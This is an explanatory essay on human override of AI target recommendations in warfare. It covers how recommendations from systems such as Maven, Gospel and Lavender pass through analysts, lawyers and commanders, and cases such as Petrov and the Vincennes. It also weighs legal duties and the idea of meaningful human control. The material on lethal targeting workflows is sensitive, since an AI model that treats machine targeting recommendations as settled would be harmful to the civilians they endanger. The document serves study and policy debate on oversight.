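# Human Override of AI Target Recommendations: The Case for It and Whether It Works

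## How an AI target recommendation reaches a human decision

Armed forces collect far more intelligence than their staffs can read, and they increasingly sort it with AI decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. A target recommendation is a proposal from such a system to attack a particular person, object or place. A reviewer is anyone who checks that recommendation, whether analyst, operator or commander. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited one system, Maven, with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Militaries that use this software generally say that a person approves each strike.

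### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Unlike decision-support software, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and point to a difference in how errors lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons operate at the moment of attack, while decision support can be used much earlier, when staff draw up target lists and choose munitions, and again afterwards, when they assess the damage. The Pentagon's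 directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*.

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person orders it to. With a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it, so it can fire because the operator was distracted. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. A buried landmine works that way, and some classifications count it as an autonomous weapon.

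The same equipment can move between these categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator must order each engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target by itself and the operator can at most supervise. Blanchard and Bruun take the Patriot as evidence that configuration, orders and rules of engagement determine whether a system counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, more than the machine's design does. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, but even a reviewer who approves everything meets that requirement.

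### From sensor to strike

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in their area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about unusual military movement nearby. It then proposes the vehicles' hiding place as a target. American procedure, which is unusually well documented, shows what would happen to that proposal next.

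**Collection.** People already influence which targets will turn up, though there are none to reject yet. Commanders set priorities, and their staffs choose which areas to cover with drones, satellites and radio receivers. Developers often have to fix general target types long before anyone deploys the system.

Software picks out possible targets in two main ways, detection and scoring. In detection, computer-vision models search images for objects, such as a launcher under netting, and label what they find. Scoring is used on people and places. For a person, the software compares data on their daily movements and contacts with data on people whom analysts already suspect, and puts the person forward if the match is close. Both methods measure resemblance, and someone has to set the threshold for a match. A candidate that falls below it may never reach a reviewer, so reviewers can reject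 only what the software displays.

The vehicle site now appears on the screen of an analyst, the first person who can reject it. Maven puts a yellow box around an object it detects in satellite or drone footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the invented case, the analyst sees a ranked list of targets with each one's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to nearby civilians. The analyst can reject a target simply by not selecting it.

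**Validation.** If time allows, the analyst can open the imagery behind the label, look for a second source and ask to have the site checked with another sensor. In deliberate targeting, where staff can plan ahead, they build a target folder of intelligence, operational and legal information. They may ask outside intelligence agencies to vet a target that is easy to mischaracterise, but the commander can proceed despite the agencies' doubts. A validation board or similar body then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders that limit when the military may use force), and it can keep the target off the target list. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

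Dynamic targeting handles targets found too late to be included in the plan, such as a vehicle column about to drive away. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and staff may have to complete them in minutes. The checks are much the same as for planned targets, but a team in the air operations centre runs many of them in parallel, with less time for detailed coordination.

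**Legal and collateral-damage review.** Staff consider the weapon and collateral damage together because the likely harm to civilians and their property depends on the weapon used. Suppose, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways do, that new intelligence shows the target preparing to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in position. The available munition has a larger blast radius, and the software supplies a new damage estimate. A military lawyer reviews the revised option and the estimate and advises on whether the strike would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. The lawyer can object but can't veto the strike. The U.S. Air Force stresses that commanders and operators make the final targeting decisions after hearing legal advice. When the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to a higher authority, in some cases the Secretary of Defense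 or the President.

**The commander's approval.** In deliberate targeting, the commander can approve, refuse or change the draft target list. By then, staff have condensed the folders into short target briefs and the plan into a summary, and a commander who rules on a long list may never see the image that led to the vehicle site being listed. In dynamic targeting, the commander may rule on a single target or may have delegated the authority to an officer in the operations centre. The Air Force reasons that whoever has the best information about the situation should have the authority to engage.

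Before the attack, someone at or near the weapon must still confirm that the target is hostile. A pilot or drone crew may have a live view of the site and notice, for example, a bus that was not in the satellite image. They probably know less than the analyst about why the site is a target, but more about what is there now. A crew that launches a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away has no such view. Some guided weapons can be diverted in flight, but an ordinary bomb cannot be stopped once released, so the last chance to abort is before release. An assessment after the attack may reveal a mistake, but it can only help with later decisions.

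A wrong recommendation therefore has to get past several people, but most of them work from material that somebody earlier in the chain selected and summarised. If the analyst accepts that the vehicles are military, the lawyer and the commander may not check that identification again. The lawyer is likely to assess whether striking them as military vehicles is legal, and the commander to weigh whether they are worth striking.

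The software also shortens the chain. Stanley has said that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In a Pentagon demonstration, he sent a detection into the targeting workflow with a "left click, right click, left click", as quoted in *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, a hostile opinion piece in Truthdig. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. That may be true, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often the smaller team would reject a wrong target.

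### Maven, the Gospel, Lavender and Delta

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its main contractor is the software company Palantir. It takes in drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a count by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS repeats. Maven displays labelled detections on a shared map, ranks options for striking a chosen target, and uses large language models to answer analysts' questions. Its intended users range from intelligence analysts to commanders. CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so some of this description comes from the company itself. Official statements have mostly concerned scale. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from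 about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, according to Harper. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets includes no count of how many began as machine detections, or of how many detections reviewers rejected. A Palantir executive told the BBC that there is "always a human that makes the ultimate decision", as quoted by Truthdig.

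Israel's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends mainly buildings and other structures. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say it gives recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. The IDF have not disclosed what data the system uses, and outside researchers assume a mixture of surveillance sources. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported after the May 2021 war in Gaza that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts examined and judged not to be a target. Those rejections could have helped correct the software's mistakes. The institute's vice president hoped that the IDF had since fixed the problem.

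Lavender concerns people, and the official and press accounts of it conflict. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian, that Lavender was an AI-powered database for identifying suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it listed as many as 37,000 men at one point. They said that intelligence staff used it when they needed names to attack, and that some of these staff approved names in Gaza with very little checking. The IDF deny using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They describe a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and say that their directives require analysts to verify each target independently. Both sides accept that analysts consult a database, but they disagree about whether a name in it amounted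 to a recommendation to attack, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system to settle the question. Blanchard and Bruun note that a related tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen arrives at a given place.

Ukraine's Delta battlefield-awareness system combines drone video, satellite imagery and reports from units on a shared digital map for commanders and front-line troops. Linked computer-vision software can pick out enemy equipment in the video, so part of Delta also recommends targets.

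### Override, automation bias and algorithm aversion

An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the system's recommendation. An analyst overrides the software by declining to pass on the vehicle site after seeing that it holds only farm trucks, but also by rejecting a real missile launcher after mistaking it for a farm truck. Because an override can be right or wrong, a count of overrides alone cannot show whether review is working.

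Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who has seen forty correct boxes in a row may accept the forty-first after only a glance. Blanchard and Bruun quote a slightly different definition, in which people trust the machine's output over their own critical thinking. The difference matters because deferring to a machine is sensible when its judgments are better than the person's, and is a bias only when people trust it more than its record warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting algorithmic advice more than its accuracy warrants. After one embarrassing false alarm, the same analyst might start dismissing correct detections, which could leave an enemy launcher free to fire, or might ignore the software's correct advice against striking the wrong site.

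American doctrine gives several people the power to reject a target, and the IDF say that their analysts must verify each one. These checks change who and what gets attacked only if those people reject the wrong targets and let the right ones through often enough with the time and information they have.

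## The case for a person who can reject a target

A military could send the software's recommendations straight to a weapon, as the Patriot does in its auto-fire mode. The argument for putting a person in between has four premises:

1. Whether soldiers may attack someone often depends on facts that sensors do not capture.
2. A person can draw on knowledge from outside the system's inputs, and can notice that a situation is unlike the examples that trained the software.
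3. Some of the judgments concern values, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.
4. Someone should answer for a killing.

The first three arguments together support contextual judgment, which means assessing a target with knowledge of the situation that the system lacks or cannot weigh. The fourth would apply even if the system never made a mistake.

### Facts that sensors miss

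International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, protects civilians who take no part in the fighting and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A person's legal status can therefore change in seconds with little change in appearance. A man lying beside a rifle may be aiming it or bleeding to death. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, gives the example of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Targeting software measures how closely a person resembles a target, and that resemblance can stay high after the person is no longer a lawful target.

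Buildings change too. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) identifies outdated data as the likely cause, though Maven's exact role in the strike remains unclear. A reviewer with a recent photograph of the site might have rejected the target, but one who checked the recommendation against the same outdated data would have found no discrepancy.

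The limits of sensors give a human reviewer no advantage over the AI if the reviewer sees only the sensor data. They support human review when the reviewer has another source, such as a second camera angle, a local informant or a nearby patrol.

Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for a stronger conclusion. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he argues that in close ground combat AI "structurally cannot" replace a person, because it compares pixels with learned patterns and does not understand what it sees. He rejects the view, which he attributes to the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among others, that more data and computing power will overcome this limitation.

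This doesn't follow as directly as he suggests. A program might recognise a raised white flag more reliably than an exhausted soldier does, even if it doesn't understand surrender, and testers can measure how often each gets it right. The case for a reviewer holds even if machines will not always be worse, as long as a person sometimes has a relevant fact that the system in use lacks.

### What Petrov knew

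The best-known example of such a person is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, when a siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. Within minutes the system reported five American missiles. Petrov told his commander that the information was false. He was right, because sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm. But he later told the Associated Press that he had been "only 50/50" (*Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

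Petrov did not know about the clouds. His main reason for doubting the alarm, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radar, which he thought more reliable, showed nothing. The radar was weaker evidence than it sounds, because it could detect missiles only well after launch and would not have shown a real attack in the first minutes either.

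The remaining evidence was the number of missiles, which the computer also had. Petrov added some knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start. He could see that the satellite's report made little sense without finding the fault that caused it. A reviewer using modern software could do the same. A trained model can give a confident label to an input unlike anything in its training data, and an analyst who cannot tell what went wrong inside the model may still know that no army would park a missile launcher at that location.

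The Petrov episode is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. If so, Petrov was one check among several, and a mistake by him in either direction might not have been final. There is also a selection effect, since people remember Petrov because he was right. If the United States had opened with a small strike on a few command posts, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

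Accounts differ on what Petrov did. According to the Associated Press interview, he reported a false alarm to his commander, while the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he decided not to report the launches, in breach of his instructions. The BBC also quotes him as saying that if he had passed the warning up, "nobody would have said a word against it". Rejecting the warning put him at personal risk when accepting it would not have, and a military that wants reviewers to reject bad targets has to take that into account.

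Keating suggests that people who call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Petrov, and he contrasts Petrov with a less reassuring case. CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had written the report, which was entirely false, and aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered. The analyst stood between the software and the operation but passed the mistake on. CNN did not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered, so the case may also include a successful human override later in the chain.

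### A girl with a radio

Even perfect data would not settle some targeting questions. Software can estimate that a strike will kill six civilians. Whether six is excessive depends on how much the target matters and how much weight those lives should have against it, and no sensor can measure either. Developers can write a limit into the program, but whoever sets that limit makes the value judgment without seeing the case.

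Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, described such a case in a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). *Book review* (Burt, 2018) dates it to 2004. Scharre's sniper team was on an exposed mountaintop in Afghanistan, near the Pakistani border, when a girl of five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long loop around them, watching. The soldiers later realised that the chirping they had heard was a radio, and that she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

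Afterwards the soldiers discussed what they would do if it happened again. They thought they might catch the person and search for a radio. Nobody brought up shooting her. Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed it, since a person's conduct makes them a combatant and she was scouting for the enemy. He told his audience that a machine programmed to follow those laws "would have killed this little girl". He still thinks shooting her would have been wrong, because she was too young to know better and, as he sees it, someone had pressed her into it.

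Scharre's last step does not follow. Even on his reading, the law permits an attack on her but does not require one, so a machine could hold fire and still comply. A programmer could also forbid attacks on anyone who appears to be a child, but only after thinking of the case in advance. The soldiers saw that her age mattered without a written rule, and they thought of searching her, an option that a ranked list of targets doesn't include.

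The story is also an imperfect example of soldiers sparing someone they knew to be a lawful target, because by Scharre's account they understood the radio only later and had no proof of what the girl was doing while she was in view. Their conversation afterwards is better evidence, since by then they knew about the radio and still nobody suggested shooting her. Had the team known at the time, they might have detained her or at least prepared for the fighters. That knowledge would also have strengthened the legal case for shooting her, so knowing more doesn't always favour restraint.

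Commanders could decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable and whom their forces must never attack, and the software could apply those limits consistently. An opponent could argue that this makes a reviewer on every strike unnecessary, since the limits would also be a human value judgment, and perhaps a calmer one. They would work for the cases the commanders foresaw. In other cases, someone has to notice that the limits no longer fit, and the reviewer is well placed to do so.

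### Taking responsibility

Ramos's essay begins with his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Because these sources all agreed, Ramos authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

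Ramos would presumably have stopped if he had known that there were Rangers in or near the line of fire. He was on the mountain, knew his men, and had plenty of the context that the argument credits to people, but it didn't help. The three reports may also have been less independent than they seemed, since a sniper who has just heard that the enemy is closing in is more likely to see a moving shape as an enemy. Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have led to a different outcome. A live map of friendly positions could have exposed such a contradiction. As a test of judgment, his case supports software that can challenge a commander at least as strongly as it supports a commander who can overrule software.

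Ramos's account better supports the idea that someone should answer for the decision. He writes that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His superiors and the wounded men could ask him what he had believed and why. Engineers can examine and correct a program, but it has no duty to explain itself and faces no consequences for being wrong.

An approval makes a person answerable only if that person could reasonably have decided otherwise. If an analyst has a few seconds, one labelled image and no means of checking it, blaming the analyst who approved the strike would mainly shield the people who designed the process. A commander could also answer for the decision to use the system, even if nobody reviewed the individual targets. Responsibility is therefore a reason to have a human decision somewhere, but it is a reason to review each strike only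 if the reviewer has a real choice.

### The objection that people are worse

People also misidentify targets, and some kill out of fear, exhaustion or revenge. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines might therefore behave better in war than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to save its own life, and it does not seek revenge. Heller (2023) similarly objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Deptula argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that responsibly designed weapons, used by experienced operators who know the law, could make the use of force more ethical than it is now.

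*Crimes of Dispassion* answers the claim that removing emotion makes killing more humane by pointing to systematic violence in colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide. The people who organised those killings did not need to be in a rage, and a process without anger may also lack pity. This weakens the claim, but it doesn't show that soldiers identify targets better than machines. In a legal reply to Heller, Bo rejects the comparison between humans and machines as flawed. She also disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave gaps in accountability, with or without AI.

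Decision-support software recommends targets whether or not a person can reject them, so nobody has to choose between the soldier and the machine. If a strike requires both a recommendation and an approval, a reviewer can only remove targets from the list. Even a vengeful or exhausted reviewer who approves everything leaves the people on the list no worse off than they would be without a reviewer.

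That answer assumes that everything else stays the same, and it may not. Developers might accept weaker matches, and commanders might use the system in more crowded places, because they expect a person to catch the mistakes. Rejecting a correct target can also lead to deaths. Reviewers also label objects, pass on reports and propose targets themselves, so their errors can endanger an innocent person whom the machine's data would not have endangered.

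### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

That is roughly what happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. According to the tapes, the Airbus climbed steadily from take-off until the missile hit it at 13,500 feet. It sent only a Mode III identification signal, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the captain heard that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards his ship.

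The F-14 label came from a misread instrument. The crew member responsible for identification had selected the airliner on screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. But the device that read identification signals did not follow the aircraft automatically. It kept reading signals from the area around the airport and picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground.

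Another crew member then began calling out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the display at that station would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what they expect. Fogarty also considered whether someone had confused the range and altitude figures. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. One officer did notice the aircraft rising, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and for much of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats.

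The crew knew a lot about the context, but most of it wrongly suggested that the aircraft was hostile. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and its fighters had flown during a naval clash in April. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the crew's timetable. It was also about three miles from the centre of an air corridor that was twenty miles wide but appeared on the ship's screen as a single line.

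About 18 nautical miles away, the captain of USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, what an F-14 could do against ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. Some of his crew remembered identifying it as a flight carrying pilgrims. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for Sides and his ship was not in the gun battle. Still, context helped his crew during the same few minutes in which it misled the other.

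Fogarty concluded that the captain of the Vincennes might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source, which is a serious point in Arkin's favour. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was less sure that the errors had mattered. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the contact would have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". These were American officers judging an American crew, but they agreed that the data had shown the aircraft climbing while the captain was told it was descending.

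Some later accounts describe the shootdown as people overruling a correct machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the shootdown as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. The US Department of Defense inquiry does not support these accounts. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still left to human judgment. A crew member had entered the first label, "unknown-assumed enemy". Aegis held data that pointed towards an airliner, but it made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The failure was that people with the right figures on their consoles relied on what colleagues told them.

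The aftermath also tests the idea that when a human makes the decision, someone will answer for it. The Pentagon first said publicly that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's investigation corrected both points, and he recommended no disciplinary action. Crist issued a letter of censure to the adviser who had failed to check the altitude, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn. Investigators could question the people involved, as they could not have questioned a machine, but the inquiry ended without a sanction for any of them.

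### What the argument leaves to evidence

The argument gives good reason to let a person refuse a strike if that person has information beyond the recommendation and won't be punished for refusing. This holds even if the software is more accurate than the reviewer overall, because the two could make mistakes in different cases. Petrov was no better than a satellite at detecting missiles, but he could judge its warning against what he knew about how wars start.

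But a reviewer who knows something the system doesn't also has to recognise when to trust that knowledge over the recommendation. The crew of the Vincennes had plenty of outside knowledge and trusted it over the altitude on their own screens. Nobody can predict from an argument about the nature of judgment whether a particular analyst will decide correctly at the end of a shift, with the next recommendation waiting. To find out, someone has to count how many wrong targets reviewers reject and how many correct ones.

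## What law and policy mean by meaningful human control

International humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, and those duties are the same whether a scout or a computer suggested the target. No treaty requires a person to approve every target that software proposes. The main written source of these duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, regards the protocol's core targeting rules as customary law, which binds every state, and the United States accepts many of them on that basis.

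### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then returns to purely civilian service before someone attacks it. The same change in use can mislead a person reviewing software's target recommendations. Suppose a drone films soldiers boarding the bus on Monday and the software labels it a troop transport, but the recommendation reaches an analyst on Thursday, when the bus is full of commuters.

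Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The bus may have met that definition on Monday but no longer met it by Thursday. A label of "troop transport, 94 per cent" can describe Monday's footage accurately and still put a civilian bus on the target list. The reviewer has to find out what the bus is doing now, because the score doesn't measure that.

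Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use. The United States long denied that this presumption was customary law, but in 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text gives a percentage for how much doubt rules out an attack. Even when a target meets the software's match threshold, the analyst still has to decide whether the remaining doubt is too great to attack.

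Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. In 2003, when the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, it said the test was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive casualties. A reviewer can therefore rely on a computer's casualty estimate to some extent, as commanders already rely on human specialists, but reasonable use also means knowing roughly what the estimate assumes. If the estimate is based on an empty road at night and the strike will take place during the morning rush, a reviewer who knows the time of the strike should not accept it.

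The rules on precautions bear most directly on review. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Looking at the bus again is probably feasible if a drone is already overhead, but it may not be if the nearest drone is an hour away and the supposed troops are about to attack.

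If a long target list left analysts no time for a second look, that may excuse them, but it is a weaker excuse for the commander who set the daily number of targets and could have chosen fewer. The duty to verify therefore applies to the design of the process as well as to the last person in it. The outdated data behind the Minab strike raises the same issue.

Article 57 also obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as hospitals do, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone crew that sees commuters boarding the bus has to stop. But the duty begins only when the problem is apparent, so it gives the passengers little protection if the crew's screen shows a labelled box and no people. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to those with the authority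 and the practical possibility to cancel. That is fair to a junior analyst who has no power to stop an attack, but it also means that fewer people have the duty when a military reserves that power for senior commanders.

None of these rules forbids relying on software, and lawyers disagree about how much reliance they allow. Blanchard and Bruun think the particular legal danger of decision support is that people rely on it too heavily when they make legal assessments, until the human becomes a "passive approver". That person has still formally verified the target.

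### From a campaign phrase to two conditions

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group pressed it to explain what that control would involve.

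Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the reasoning in a 2016 briefing for the group. They started from a view they thought most people shared, that a machine should not apply force without any human control. They added that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, with no real awareness of the situation, does not have substantive control. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude such cases. Roff and Moyes wrote that meaningful control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment and action, and accountability.

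In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain why such things together amount to control. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza and proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. Their "system" includes the people and procedures as well as the machine.

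Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. In the bus example, the outcome should change if the passengers are commuters instead of soldiers. If the software uses Monday's footage and the analyst sees only that footage, the strike goes ahead whoever is on the bus, so the system fails the tracking condition even though a human approved the target. If the analyst has a live view and can stop the strike, the system can respond to the change of passengers.

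Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the software keeps a "troop transport" label for five days after the last sighting. A commander who knows this and approves the strike anyway would probably meet both requirements. But suppose only an engineer at the contractor knows about the setting, and the engineer has no idea how the military uses the labels. If the commander accepts responsibility without knowing about the setting, nobody meets both requirements.

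Neither tracking nor tracing strictly requires a person to review each target. A weapon that reliably recognised civilians and broke off its attack could satisfy tracking by itself, and the officer who deployed it could satisfy tracing. Supporters of autonomous weapons can therefore accept this account of control, which some campaigners would see as a defect. The account also doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, and an inspector couldn't determine this by watching an analyst at work.

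### Five tests for a reviewer

The legal duties and the two conditions are easier to apply to a reviewer as five working tests:

1. **Information.** The reviewer can see evidence about the target beyond the recommendation itself, and can tell how old it is. This follows from the duty to verify. For the bus, it means a current image, or at least the date of the footage behind the label.
2. **Time.** The reviewer has long enough to examine the evidence and to get an answer to a doubt before the attack. Being able to request another drone pass is no help if the strike will happen first.
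3. **Competence.** The reviewer knows what the software's labels and scores mean, how it tends to fail, and what the law protects. An analyst who doesn't know that labels persist for five days has no particular reason to ask about Monday.
4. **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can stop the attack, or can pass the doubt to someone who will consider it and can stop it, without punishment for a reasonable refusal. The duty to cancel has little effect without this.
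5. **Answerability.** An identifiable person has to explain the decision afterwards, from a record of what they saw and when. Since nobody can fairly answer for a decision without a real choice, this test depends on the other four.

The same person does not have to pass all of these tests. The analyst may have the information and the commander the authority. Together they can provide real review, but not if the summary the commander receives leaves out the analyst's doubts.

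The tests are stricter than the law in some cases. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile might fail the time test even if it did everything feasible. The tests also describe only a reviewer's opportunity to make a good decision, and a reviewer can have that opportunity and still approve the bus as a target.

### American policy

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and situations. It added that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use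 a weapon, and need not control it manually.

This flexibility is practical because a missile-defence battery and a drone that hunts vehicles in a town need different kinds of supervision, and a fixed rule might make the battery useless. The directive also has specific requirements, including realistic testing, training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and senior review before the military develops or fields most kinds of autonomous weapon. But an outsider can't tell from the word "appropriate" when the level of judgment is too low.

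For targeting software, the more serious problem is that the directive omits decision support. It covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, but not the software that presents those targets to the operator. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the omission to a "flawed presumption" that decision support preserves human judgment because it only shapes the use of force. They argue that the software structures the decision before the human takes part. Under the directive, an operator who clicks on the bus has selected a target, even if every option on the screen came from old footage. In their memo, written after Maven's use in the war with Iran, they still treat the directive as current policy and ask the Pentagon to extend it to decision support.

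Despite the omission, the law of war, the rules of engagement and targeting doctrine still apply to a target from Maven as they do to any other. But they have no equivalent of the directive's requirements for testing, controls and senior review that would apply to the software that produces the target list.

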